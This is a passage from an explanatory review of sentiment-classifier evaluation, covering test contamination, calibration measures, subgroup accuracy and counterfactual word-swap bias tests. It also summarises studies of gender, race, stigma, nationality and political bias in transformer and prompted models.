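The problem also affects fine-tuned models. Paredes Amorin and colleagues left FinBERT out of two of their tests because it had been trained on those datasets. One was Financial PhraseBank, a collection of labelled sentences from financial texts. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) lists scores of 99.8% to 99.9% on Financial PhraseBank for a finance-specific RoBERTa model. People disagree on this task, so scores this high probably mean that the model had been trained on the same sentences. The study also found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on this dataset between Claude Opus 4.5 and the older open model Qwen 2.5.

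New test data is the best protection against contamination. The Nepali tweets run up to August 2026, and the researchers collected the model answers in early October. The pretraining text may have included some of the tweets, but it could not have included their new labels.

### Other kinds of text

A classifier's high accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence that it will be accurate on other kinds of text. The psychotherapy study used a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews to score what people said in therapy sessions, and it cites the model's high SST-2 accuracy as important support for the claim that the model can tell positive from negative. But a reviewer describes a film to judge it, while a client in therapy may describe a painful event calmly, or with relief that it is over. Only a test on labelled therapy sessions could show whether the accuracy carries over.

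In *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, Suslov and Hashimoto (2026) had the open model Gemma 4 31B rate 10,889 sentences from novels on a scale from 1 to 10. They trained five BERT models on these ratings and tested them on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, which two people had rated. Measured by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the human one, no model beat a program that gave every sentence a 5.

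This result occurs because about 84% of the human ratings were between 4 and 6, so a guess of 5 was never more than one point off for those sentences. A model that distinguishes between sentences will rate some of them 3 or 7 and be further off. The table separates the two groups. The middle column is calculated from the published errors in the other two columns.

| Model | All 1,923 sentences | 1,618 rated 4 to 6 | 305 rated below 4 or above 6 |
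|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.96 |
| BERT-base, trained on Gemma's ratings | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.66 |

The constant guess, like a program that labels every text neutral, can't help a reader find the emotional passages. BERT-base scores those passages far more accurately than the constant guess does. The RoBERTa model trained on tweets did much worse than BERT-base. Part of its error could come from converting its output to the ten-point scale, but it was also worse at ranking the sentences from negative to positive, which doesn't depend on the scale.

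Suslov and Hashimoto noticed that Gemma tended to give very negative scores to sentences about violence, death or crime, even when the context was positive. Although the model was released in 2026, it still had the old problem of confusing an unpleasant topic with the writer's feeling. The BERT models learned from Gemma's ratings, so they may have picked up the same fault.

### Calibration of the probabilities

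Many users act on a classifier's probabilities as well as its labels, for example by having a person check every prediction below 0.7. This works only if the probabilities are reliable. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about 100 texts and gets 85 right, and 60% confident about another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, which average to an ECE of 0.05.

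A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

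Cook and Song compared ways of getting a confidence score from prompted open models on five classification datasets, of which only SST-5 concerns sentiment. In one method, the model gave its label and then chose a phrase from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". On average, this gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.64. Confidence computed from the probabilities of the label's tokens had a worse ECE, 0.22, but a better AUROC, 0.76. The choice between the two methods hardly affected accuracy. The most accurate models were not the best calibrated. Gemma 4 31B had an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.19 with token probabilities, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B had an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of 0.05 with its best method.

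Developers can often reduce the error by dividing the model's scores by a temperature chosen to best fit a small labelled sample. With two classes, this doesn't change any predicted label. Cook and Song expect the method to help but did not test it.

The size of the error is uncertain because it depends on how many groups the analyst uses. Chatterjee and Barber ran four public sentiment classifiers, including a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, on Amazon reviews. Using many small groups consistently overstated the error, and the common choice of ten groups gave inconsistent results for the two models trained on SST-2. Their alternative avoids choosing a number of groups by sorting the predictions by probability and comparing each one with its neighbour. It came closer to the reference value for all four models.

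### How an average hides a small group

Overall accuracy can rise even while a classifier gets worse on a small group of texts. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 reviews, for example, a new version of a classifier could make more errors than the old one on the 200 reviews that mention a particular country, yet fewer errors overall.

| Reviews | Number | Correct, old version | Correct, new version |
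|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the country | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,310 (95%) | 9,408 (96%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,430 (94.3%) | 9,508 (95.1%) |

The new version has higher overall accuracy, but on reviews that mention the country it does no better than guessing at random between two labels. The one-point gain on the other reviews adds 98 correct answers, while the ten-point loss on the small group removes only 20, so a developer who looked only at the total would choose the new version. Macro-F1 might not reveal the problem, because it gives equal weight to each sentiment label, not to each group of texts.

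A separate score for the 200 reviews would reveal it, if the test contains enough of them. If only 20 reviews mentioned the country and the classifier got 12 right, its accuracy would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. A set of 872 film-review sentences is unlikely to contain even 20 that name the same country.

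## How tests with swapped identity words measure bias

To find out how a classifier treats different countries or social groups, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ only in the word for a person or group, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". These are called counterfactual pairs, and the difference between the two sentiment scores in a pair is the score gap. Nobody has to know the correct score, because the test requires only that both sentences get the same one. Géron's map of the film scores came from a test of this kind, which put many country names into the same sentence.

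### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the best-known collection of such sentences. Its sentences come from eleven short templates, each with a slot for a person. Seven of the templates also have a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The other four express no emotion, as in "I saw [person] in the market".

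Sixty words or phrases can fill the person slot. Forty are first names common among African Americans or European Americans, such as Latisha, Jamel, Heather and Frank, with ten for each combination of race and gender. The other twenty form ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my daughter" and "my son". Each emotion template takes twenty emotion words in turn, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The seven templates with an emotion word give 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences and the four without one give 4 × 60 = 240, for a total of 8,640.

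The templates and emotion words form 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 combinations. To test for gender bias, the researchers compared the scores for the ten "she" and "he" pairs in each combination. They also compared the average score for the female names with the average for the male names, for a total of 11 × 144 = 1,584 comparisons per system. For race, they compared only the averages for the two sets of names, which required 144 comparisons.

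A paired t-test then estimates whether the gaps lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It computes

t = d̄ / (s/√n),

where d̄ is the mean gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 competition entries for both kinds of bias, which required 438 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 of these would look significant even if no system had any bias. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

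### The 2018 results

Fifty teams submitted the 219 entries to a competition on emotion in tweets and ran them on the corpus without knowing its purpose. Each entry scored text from 0 to 1 for the intensity of one emotion or for valence (how positive the text is). Most of the systems predated transformers and used word lists, linear models or recurrent networks, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

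| Task | Entries | Significant gender difference | Significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 34 | 35 |
| Fear | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| Joy | 45 | 33 | 37 |
| Sadness | 46 | 34 | 40 |
| Valence | 36 | 31 | 33 |

About 75% of entries showed a significant gender difference on the emotion tasks, and 86% did on valence. Of the 36 valence entries, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men. The results for race were more one-sided, with 29 entries giving higher scores to sentences with European American names and 4 to those with African American names. Most entries also predicted more anger, fear and sadness for African American names.

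The gaps were small on average, at most 0.03 among the entries with a significant difference, but the largest gap for a single comparison was 0.34. These gaps can't be compared directly with the film example's gap of 0.81, because the competition systems predicted intensity, while DistilBERT's score is a probability.

Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of comparisons. If the mean gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, t is 8.0 with 1,584 comparisons, which easily passes the corrected threshold. With only the 44 gender comparisons that use neutral sentences, meaning those with no emotion word, t is 1.3. This helps explain why just 5 of the 36 valence entries showed a significant gender difference on the neutral sentences, even though the gaps there were slightly larger on average.

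Race differences were more common than gender differences, but smaller. Averaging over twenty names reduces the effect of any single name, which makes a small, consistent difference easier to detect. The table therefore doesn't prove that the systems reacted more strongly to race than to gender.

A test can also find no significant difference when swapping the identity words changes the scores substantially. On the anger task, 12 entries showed no significant gender difference. When these entries scored the female sentence higher, the gap averaged 0.042, and when they scored it lower, the gap averaged 0.043. Both figures are about twice the average for all anger entries, but the gaps ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. Most of the entries without a significant difference also performed poorly on real tweets.

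### Average gaps and contingency tables

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues adapted the corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German and scored sentences on a five-step scale, from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive. Their measure of bias is the average score gap:

average gap = [(R(a₁) − R(b₁)) + (R(a₂) − R(b₂)) + … + (R(aₙ) − R(bₙ))] / n.

Here R is the classifier's score, a₁ is the first sentence with the word for the privileged group, and b₁ is the same sentence with the word for the minority group or for women. A positive average means the classifier gives the second group lower scores. The average can range from −4 to 4.

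Many small changes in score can produce the same average gap as a few extreme ones. Suppose two classifiers each score 100 pairs. Changing the identity word lowers 12 of classifier A's scores by one step each, so its average gap is 12 × 1 / 100 = 0.12. The same change lowers only 3 of classifier B's scores, but by four steps each, so its average gap is also 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12.

A contingency table separates the two cases by counting how often each combination of scores occurs. The rows give the score with the first identity word and the columns the score with the second. Pairs with no gap fall on the diagonal. This is a possible table for classifier A:

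| First word ↓ / second word → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

And this is the table for classifier B:

| First word ↓ / second word → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
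| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Classifier B changes the labels of three texts from very positive to very negative, which would matter more to a company that acts only on extreme scores. The variance of the gaps also differs, at 0.11 for A and 0.47 for B, but only the table shows which labels are involved. The table would also show gaps that cancel out, because they would appear on both sides of the diagonal.

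Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the extreme pattern in a German word-count model, which often changed its label from very positive to very negative when the sentence named a minority group. In their charts, they shaded average gaps of up to 3% of the scale, equal to the 0.12 in this example, but called that limit arbitrary. A gap that small may still be unacceptable in some applications.

### When the score should stay the same

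These tests rest on an invariance norm, the rule that a score should not change when only the identity word does. This norm resembles counterfactual fairness, which *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) describes as requiring that a decision about someone stay the same if that person belonged to a different social group. A word swap is much simpler, because it changes one sign of a person's group and leaves out everything else that might have been different in that person's life.

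The norm that swapping an identity word should not change the sentiment score is convincing when the rest of the sentence settles what the writer feels. "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry" report the same anger. The norm is less convincing when the swap changes the meaning. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives an example from question answering, where a system should give different birth years for Adam Smith and Bessie Smith. Similarly, in sentiment classification, "Critics compared the director to Hitchcock" is praise, but not if Hitchcock is replaced with Ed Wood, who is famous for bad films. "The company finally appointed a woman to its board" sounds approving, while the same sentence about a man sounds odd or sarcastic.

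If the score is meant to reflect how pleasant a topic is, different scores for France and Afghanistan may be defensible, but different scores for "my son feels devastated" and "my daughter feels devastated" are much harder to defend.

*FairPair* (2024) points out that some groups, such as people with disabilities, have no natural counterpart to swap in. Changing "The blind man smiled" to "The sighted man smiled" produces an unusual sentence, because writers rarely mention that someone can see. To avoid this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually left the majority group unnamed. One of their German pairs has "ihm" (him) in one sentence and "dem Türken" (the Turkish man) in the other. Both sentences sound natural, but the swap replaces a pronoun with a noun as well as adding a nationality, and either change could affect the score.

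A classifier that labels every text neutral is not useful, but it passes the test with a gap of zero on every pair, so the gap means little without the accuracy.

### What a name conveys

Names make convenient test words because they fit into almost any sentence, but a name conveys more than race and gender. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* draws on five surveys with about 11,500 responses in total. In these surveys, Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. A lower sentiment score for sentences with such names could therefore reflect an association with class, race or both.

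The choice of names within a group also matters. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly chose it, as with Jalen and Nia, than if less educated Black mothers did, as with DaShawn and Tanisha. The Equity Evaluation Corpus includes Tanisha but not Jalen or Nia. Names can also suggest age. Nancy and Roger, both in the corpus, probably make many Americans think of older people than Justin does.

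Language models complicate tests that swap names, because they split rare names into several tokens. An and Rudinger examined 5,748 first names and found that White names and male names were much more likely than others to be single tokens. They then tested 686 names on a BERT model that answers questions about social situations. The number of tokens affected the model's answers even among names of the same race and gender. Race and gender also affected the answers among names with the same number of tokens, although single-token Asian male and female names were indistinguishable from each other. The study didn't test sentiment classification, but the same problem can arise whenever a transformer processes names.

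Averaging over ten or twenty names reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't remove the effect of a property that most names on a list share, such as rarity or an association with poverty. A gap between two sets of names is therefore evidence that the classifier treats the names differently, but attributing the gap to race alone requires further tests. Matching the lists for frequency and token length would help. A gap caused by rare names can still be harmful, because people with those names would get the lower scores whatever the cause.

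### Rewordings and flawed pairs

Some sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus are unnatural. For example, the template "[person] goes to the school in our neighborhood" produces "My father goes to the school in our neighborhood". This matters because the result often changes from one reasonable wording to another.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on valence data from the 2018 competition and tested it on the seven emotion templates and 40 rewordings they wrote. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They used a t-test for each version to determine whether the model scored male sentences higher, female sentences higher, or neither. The result differed from that for the original template in 13 of the 40 cases. A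 significant difference in favour of men disappeared in nine cases and appeared in three, and the direction of the difference reversed in one.

The results are less damaging to the method than a count of 13 in 40 suggests, because a small change in the gap can move a result across the significance threshold. 28 of the rewordings favoured men and one favoured women, so a test that combined many wordings would have found a fairly consistent direction. But a researcher who relied on one template could easily have reached a different conclusion. The t-tests on the full corpus have the same weakness, because they treat 1,584 comparisons as separate evidence although all of them come from eleven templates.

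Wording had a larger effect when Seshadri and colleagues tested a pretrained model's word predictions instead of its sentiment scores. The model associated 67% of positive traits more strongly with men when the template was "[target] was [attribute]", but 6% when it was "[target] can be described as [attribute]". *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models and other ways of building the test sentences.

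The answer format can also matter when the model is prompted. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which models judged applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the models rated or ranked the applicants made almost as much difference as the applicants' apparent group.

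Sentences from crowd workers are more varied than templates but contain more mistakes. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined samples from four collections of paired sentences, not including the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The share of sampled tests with none of the problems it identified ranged from 0% in one part of StereoSet, which is crowdsourced, to 58% in Winogender, which uses templates. In CrowS-Pairs, also crowdsourced, the share was 3%.

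Some sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs would count in an average score gap without giving clear evidence of bias against a group of people. One pair reads "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money", which makes no sense with "rich". Another changes "He is Asian and nerdy" to "She is white and outgoing", so a score gap could come from the race, the gender or the personality. A third compares a Scottish horse with an American one.

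Researchers can repair some faulty pairs. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), an expert reviewed every pair in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet without knowing which dataset it came from. The expert found that the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences often needed to be swapped, especially in CrowS-Pairs. In a test that subtracts one sentence's score from the other's, having them the wrong way round would reverse the sign of the gap.

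### Test sentences from language models

Writing varied sentences by hand is slow, and few people know the stereotypes about every group. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, used language models for both tasks. The user supplies a type of bias and the groups to compare, for example gender with "he" and "she". A language model then works through these steps:

1. It lists concepts that stereotypes connect with each group, such as "engineer" or "homemaker".
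2. It writes a sentence that combines a group with one of its concepts.
3. It rewrites the sentence for the other groups, leaving the rest of the meaning unchanged.
4. It produces further versions with different words, different grammar or new topics, and rewrites these for the other groups too.

If no identity word changes in the third step, the program discards the sentence. In the fourth step, the instructions also call for sentences with the opposite sentiment, because 78% to 93% of the initial sentences were positive.

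The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, both now old models, to generate sentences that test for seven types of bias: age, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and sexual orientation. The ChatGPT set has much more varied language than the 2018 corpus.

| | Equity Evaluation Corpus | BTC-SAM with ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of bias | 2 | 7 |
| Sentences | 8,640 | 23,562 |
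| Different words | 135 | 5,693 |
| Average words per sentence | 7 | 22 |

Kardkovács and colleagues ran the tests on 14 public classifiers, including the DistilBERT model from the film example. A classifier failed a test if its scores for any two groups differed by more than 0.2. On average, about 118 of the original sentences failed per classifier. Versions with different words exposed another 51 failures that the originals had not, and versions with different grammar exposed another 8. For example, "He/She immersed himself/herself in coding" passed, but "Immersed in coding, he/she effortlessly created intricate algorithms" failed.

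A flawed pair of sentences can also produce a failure, so a higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a better test. CrowS-Pairs has many flawed pairs. Averaged over the 14 classifiers, 17% of the BTC-SAM tests for religion failed, compared with 15% of those in CrowS-Pairs. For disability, the rates were 21% for BTC-SAM and 32% for CrowS-Pairs.

Comparing more groups also makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. Each race or nationality test in BTC-SAM covers up to five groups, which gives ten pairs, and the test fails if any pair has a large gap. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect for random scores that follow a normal distribution. With six groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.25 times the average gap with two, even if no group differs from the others. A map of film scores for many countries needs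 the same caution, since the gap between the most extreme pair will look large partly because there are so many pairs.

The generated pairs also contain errors. Automatic checks removed 1,279 tests, and two of the researchers removed another 635 by hand. In one pair, the model turned a Christian Sunday school into a Muslim "Friday school", which the researchers could not identify as a real institution. In another example, a Christian athlete trains for a basketball tournament, a Jewish one for the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim one for a Kabaddi tournament. If the scores differ, the sporting event could be the reason rather than the athlete's religion. A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it could still introduce stereotypes, so someone has to read the sentences before using them.

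Using more sentences makes a test less likely to miss a bias, but no set of sentences can rule out bias entirely. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a classifier could show no bias on their sentences and still harm the same groups in practice, because the tests don't cover every bias or every kind of text. For example, a classifier that shows no bias on the Equity Evaluation Corpus could still be biased in how it scores sentences that mention Afghanistan, because no sentence in the corpus names a country.

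### Errors on text by different groups

Swap tests measure how a classifier's output changes with the people a text mentions, but not how well it handles text written by different groups of people. Kiritchenko and Mohammad said they had not examined this, and cited earlier evidence that language software handles text by some racial groups poorly.

To study bias against groups of writers, researchers collect texts from each group, have people label the sentiment, and calculate the classifier's error rate for each group. If a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 posts by one group and 150 of 1,000 by another, its error rates are 5% and 15%. If the second group writes in a dialect that was rare in the training data, the classifier may misread ordinary expressions of approval. A swap test could miss this problem because the classifier might give "My son feels happy" and "My daughter feels happy"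 identical scores.

A classifier that lowers its scores for certain names may still have equal error rates for both groups of writers if their posts rarely contain names, or if the score changes are too small to alter a label.

Error rates come from real text and count mistakes that users encounter. But they require correct labels and information about the writers, neither of which a swap test needs. The cause of a difference between groups is also harder to identify, because one group may write shorter posts, use more irony or discuss subjects on which people disagree more. Annotators who don't know a dialect may also mislabel posts written in it, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes would then appear accurate.

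## Which social biases have been found in transformer classifiers

*Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models* (Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan, 2023) reports one of the broadest tests of public sentiment classifiers. The researchers used a list, drawn from earlier psychological research, of 93 conditions that are stigmatised in the United States, meaning that many people there look down on them. The list includes illnesses, disabilities, poverty, drug use and criminal records, as well as ethnic and religious groups. The researchers added 29 conditions without a stigma, such as being married, healthy or a college graduate, and put every condition into two sentences that contained little else. For depression, these were "They are people who have depression" and "These are people who have depression".

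### Stigmatised conditions and disability

All four classifiers tested labelled sentences about stigmatised conditions "negative" more often than sentences about other conditions. The gap in the table is the share labelled negative for stigmatised conditions minus the share for the others.

| Classifier | Number of labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 3 | 0.58 |
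| BERTweet | 3 | 0.51 |
| SiEBERT | 2 | 0.28 |

The first classifier is the one from the film example. Its gap of 0.65 would arise if, for example, it labelled 80% of the sentences about stigmatised conditions negative and 15% of the others. This gap isn't comparable to the film sentence's gap of 0.81, which is a difference between two probabilities rather than two shares of sentences.

All four classifiers gave "They are people" and "These are people" a neutral or positive label, so the added condition must have caused the negative labels. The lack of a neutral class, which Nils Reimers gave as the main reason for the film result, can't fully explain them, because Twitter-RoBERTa and BERTweet have a neutral class and still labelled most of the sentences about stigmatised conditions negative. For 27 of the 93 conditions, including illiteracy and having less than a high school education, all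 four classifiers labelled every sentence negative.

A negative label for "They are people who have lung cancer" is defensible if a score should reflect how pleasant the topic is, since illness is an unpleasant topic. The list also includes sex offenders and drug dealers, and few readers would call a negative label for them a social bias. For people who have been raped, who are also on the list, the label could reflect the crime rather than the victim.

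The comparison conditions make the problem worse because part of each gap comes from pleasant words in the comparison group. The only contrast for the whole disease category, including several cancers, is "healthy", a positive word. The contrasts for physical traits include the compliments "beautiful", "handsome" and "attractive". A fairer test would use sentences that already express a feeling, such as "My neighbour with diabetes is wonderful company", and compare them with the same sentences without the illness.

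The objection is weaker for some disabilities. All four classifiers labelled "They are people who are completely deaf" negative, although the sentence describes no bad event and many deaf people don't regard deafness as a misfortune. But the study's only contrast for disability is "fertile", so it has no sentence about hearing people for comparison. The word "completely" could also have lowered the score.

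One result doesn't fit an explanation based on stigma. "Caucasian" was the only one of the 29 comparison conditions that every classifier always labelled negative. "European American", another of those conditions, describes much the same people but was labelled negative less often. The classifiers' labels evidently depended on the contexts in which a word usually appears, and not only on the social standing of the group.

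Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, tested three prompted models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 93 stigmas. They asked the models for advice instead of sentiment labels. In one scenario, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who has one of the stigmas. The models gave the biased answer in 60% of cases for stigmas that people perceive as threatening, such as a criminal record, but in 11% for sociodemographic ones, such as old age or being Asian American.

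For those percentages, the researchers counted any answer without a clear yes or no as unbiased, which may hide some bias. But the answer key is the same for every stigma, so reluctance to hire a sex offender counts as bias just as reluctance to hire a deaf person does. The difference between 60% and 11% therefore reflects both prejudice and caution that many people would share.

### Countries and personal names

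The film test changed the name of a country, but Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, changed the names of people and used real tweets instead of templates. They collected 8,891 random English tweets, used software to find the personal names, and replaced them with common names from different countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They then ran four public classifiers built for Twitter, for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language. The sentiment model had more than 4 million downloads a month.

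The table shows how the number of tweets with a given label changed, in per cent, compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Anger | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.0 | −4.9 | +4.0 | +22.0 |
| United Kingdom | +5.4 | −4.6 | +2.7 | +23.5 |
| France | +7.7 | −4.0 | −2.5 | +10.5 |
| India | +7.9 | −4.4 | +8.7 | +10.0 |
| Poland | +3.4 | −6.3 | −2.4 | +9.5 |
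| Morocco | +4.2 | −5.2 | +60.3 | +2.0 |

Names from every country, including the US and Britain, made the sentiment labels more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes think this happens because a random name makes a tweet less natural. The +5.0 for American names is therefore not evidence of bias against Americans, and only differences between countries are informative.

Those differences are small for sentiment. The changes in the three sentiment labels imply that about 20% of the original tweets were labelled negative. American names raised this share to about 21.0% and Indian names to about 21.6%, a difference of about 6 tweets in 1,000. The order of the countries also depends on the label, since Polish names produced fewer negative labels than American names but also fewer positive ones.

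The effect of Moroccan names on anger is much larger. Judging from the published changes, the share of tweets labelled as angry rose from about 18% to about 29%. The emotion classifier has to choose between joy, optimism, anger and sadness, which may make the effect larger, but names from other countries did not produce a similar effect with the same four options. Moroccan names also suggest that someone is Arab or Muslim, so the effect may not be about nationality itself.

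The hate speech classifier showed the opposite pattern, with the largest increases for names from English-speaking countries. An increase of 22% amounts to around 2 extra tweets in 1,000, because fewer than about 1% of the original tweets had this label. It is unclear which group this harms, because the study used no human labels. The classifier may have wrongly flagged harmless tweets with American names, or it may have missed hateful ones with Moroccan names.

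Country bias also appears in prompted models and in text other than film reviews. Agnieszka Choczyńska (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Polish economic news headlines. Changing the country named in a sentence consistently changed its sentiment score. References to gender or political parties had a considerably weaker effect.

The rule that swapping country names shouldn't change the score is hard to apply to economic headlines. A fall in German exports is bad news for Germany and probably for its Polish suppliers, while a fall in a competitor's exports could be good news for a Polish reader. Different scores for different countries can be reasonable if the classifier is asked to judge whether the news is good or bad, but they are errors if it is asked to judge only the tone of the wording.

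### Politicians

A politician's name, unlike an ordinary first name, refers to a particular person with a public record. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) examined a model they had built by fine-tuning a Polish RoBERTa. Twenty annotators had rated 10,000 texts for it, mostly political posts from social media. The model accurately predicted valence, or how positive a text is, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings.

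The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then in neutral and politically charged sentences. They used regression to estimate how far each party's politicians scored above those of Zjednoczona Prawica, the right-wing coalition then in government. The estimates are in points on a scale from 0 to 100 and control for the politician's gender.

| Party or coalition | Position | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
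|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trzecia Droga | Centre-right | +5.7 | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Koalicja Obywatelska | Centre | +5.8 | +3.7 | +2.3 |
| Nowa Lewica | Left | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Konfederacja | Right to far right | +6.2 | +8.4 | +2.6 |

Every opposition group, including Konfederacja, scored higher than the government, so a simple preference for the left can't explain the pattern. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that hostility to the government may have been stronger than ideology. They link part of the bias to the annotators' ratings, because the bias shrank when they retrained the model without texts mentioning these politicians.

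The sample was very small, with 22 politicians in five groups after the regression excluded two whom the training texts never mentioned. The standard error for Konfederacja's 6.2 points is 3.1, so the true difference could be close to zero. The evidence that party matters at all is stronger. When the researchers shuffled the party labels at random, differences as large as the real ones appeared in only 0.8% of trials for names alone and 4.9% for neutral sentences.

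*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) ran a much larger test on prompted models. The test inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models labelled the sentiment towards the politician in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels. One sentence reads roughly "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", and its sentiment towards X shouldn't depend on who X is.

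To measure how much the labels changed, the researchers calculated the entropy for each sentence:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃).

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names for which the model chose positive, neutral and negative, and a share of zero adds nothing. If every name gets the same label, H is 0. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.47 if 90% of the names get one label and 10% another, and 1 if the names are split evenly between two labels. The model's inconsistency is the average of H over all 450 sentences.

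Every model was inconsistent in every language. Entropy doesn't show which politicians benefit, so the researchers also compared average scores. Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre scored better than those of the right and far right. This pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

Larger models labelled the sentences more accurately but also showed stronger political bias. In Arabic, for example, Llama 3 70B scored far-right politicians lower, while the 8-billion-parameter version showed no significant difference. This may be because larger models have learned more about individual politicians. Faulty name substitutions are unlikely to explain the bias, since the researchers had excluded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical. All seven models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

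The Polish and multilingual studies both found lower scores for some right-wing politicians, but their results for the far right differ. Konfederacja, a far-right party, scored above the Polish government, whereas the far right scored low in the multilingual test. A researcher comparing coverage of parties therefore can't assume that every model gives lower scores to parties further to the right.

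### Hate speech and other tasks for prompted models

An experiment on hate speech detection, a different task from sentiment classification, shows how little an accuracy figure reveals about bias. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They prompted four recent models from Chinese developers, and every model had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full test collection of 3,728 texts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful texts and the share of non-hateful texts that a model classifies correctly.

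Even so, some labels changed when only the name of the group did.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with different labels for different groups | Extra misses for women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | No clear difference |

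The last column is a model's error rate for women minus its average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.2%) but about 0.9% of those about the other groups, a difference of 8.3 points. For example, it treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. These 30 errors hardly affect a score based on 3,728 texts, even though Hy4's error rate for women is about ten times its rate for the other groups.

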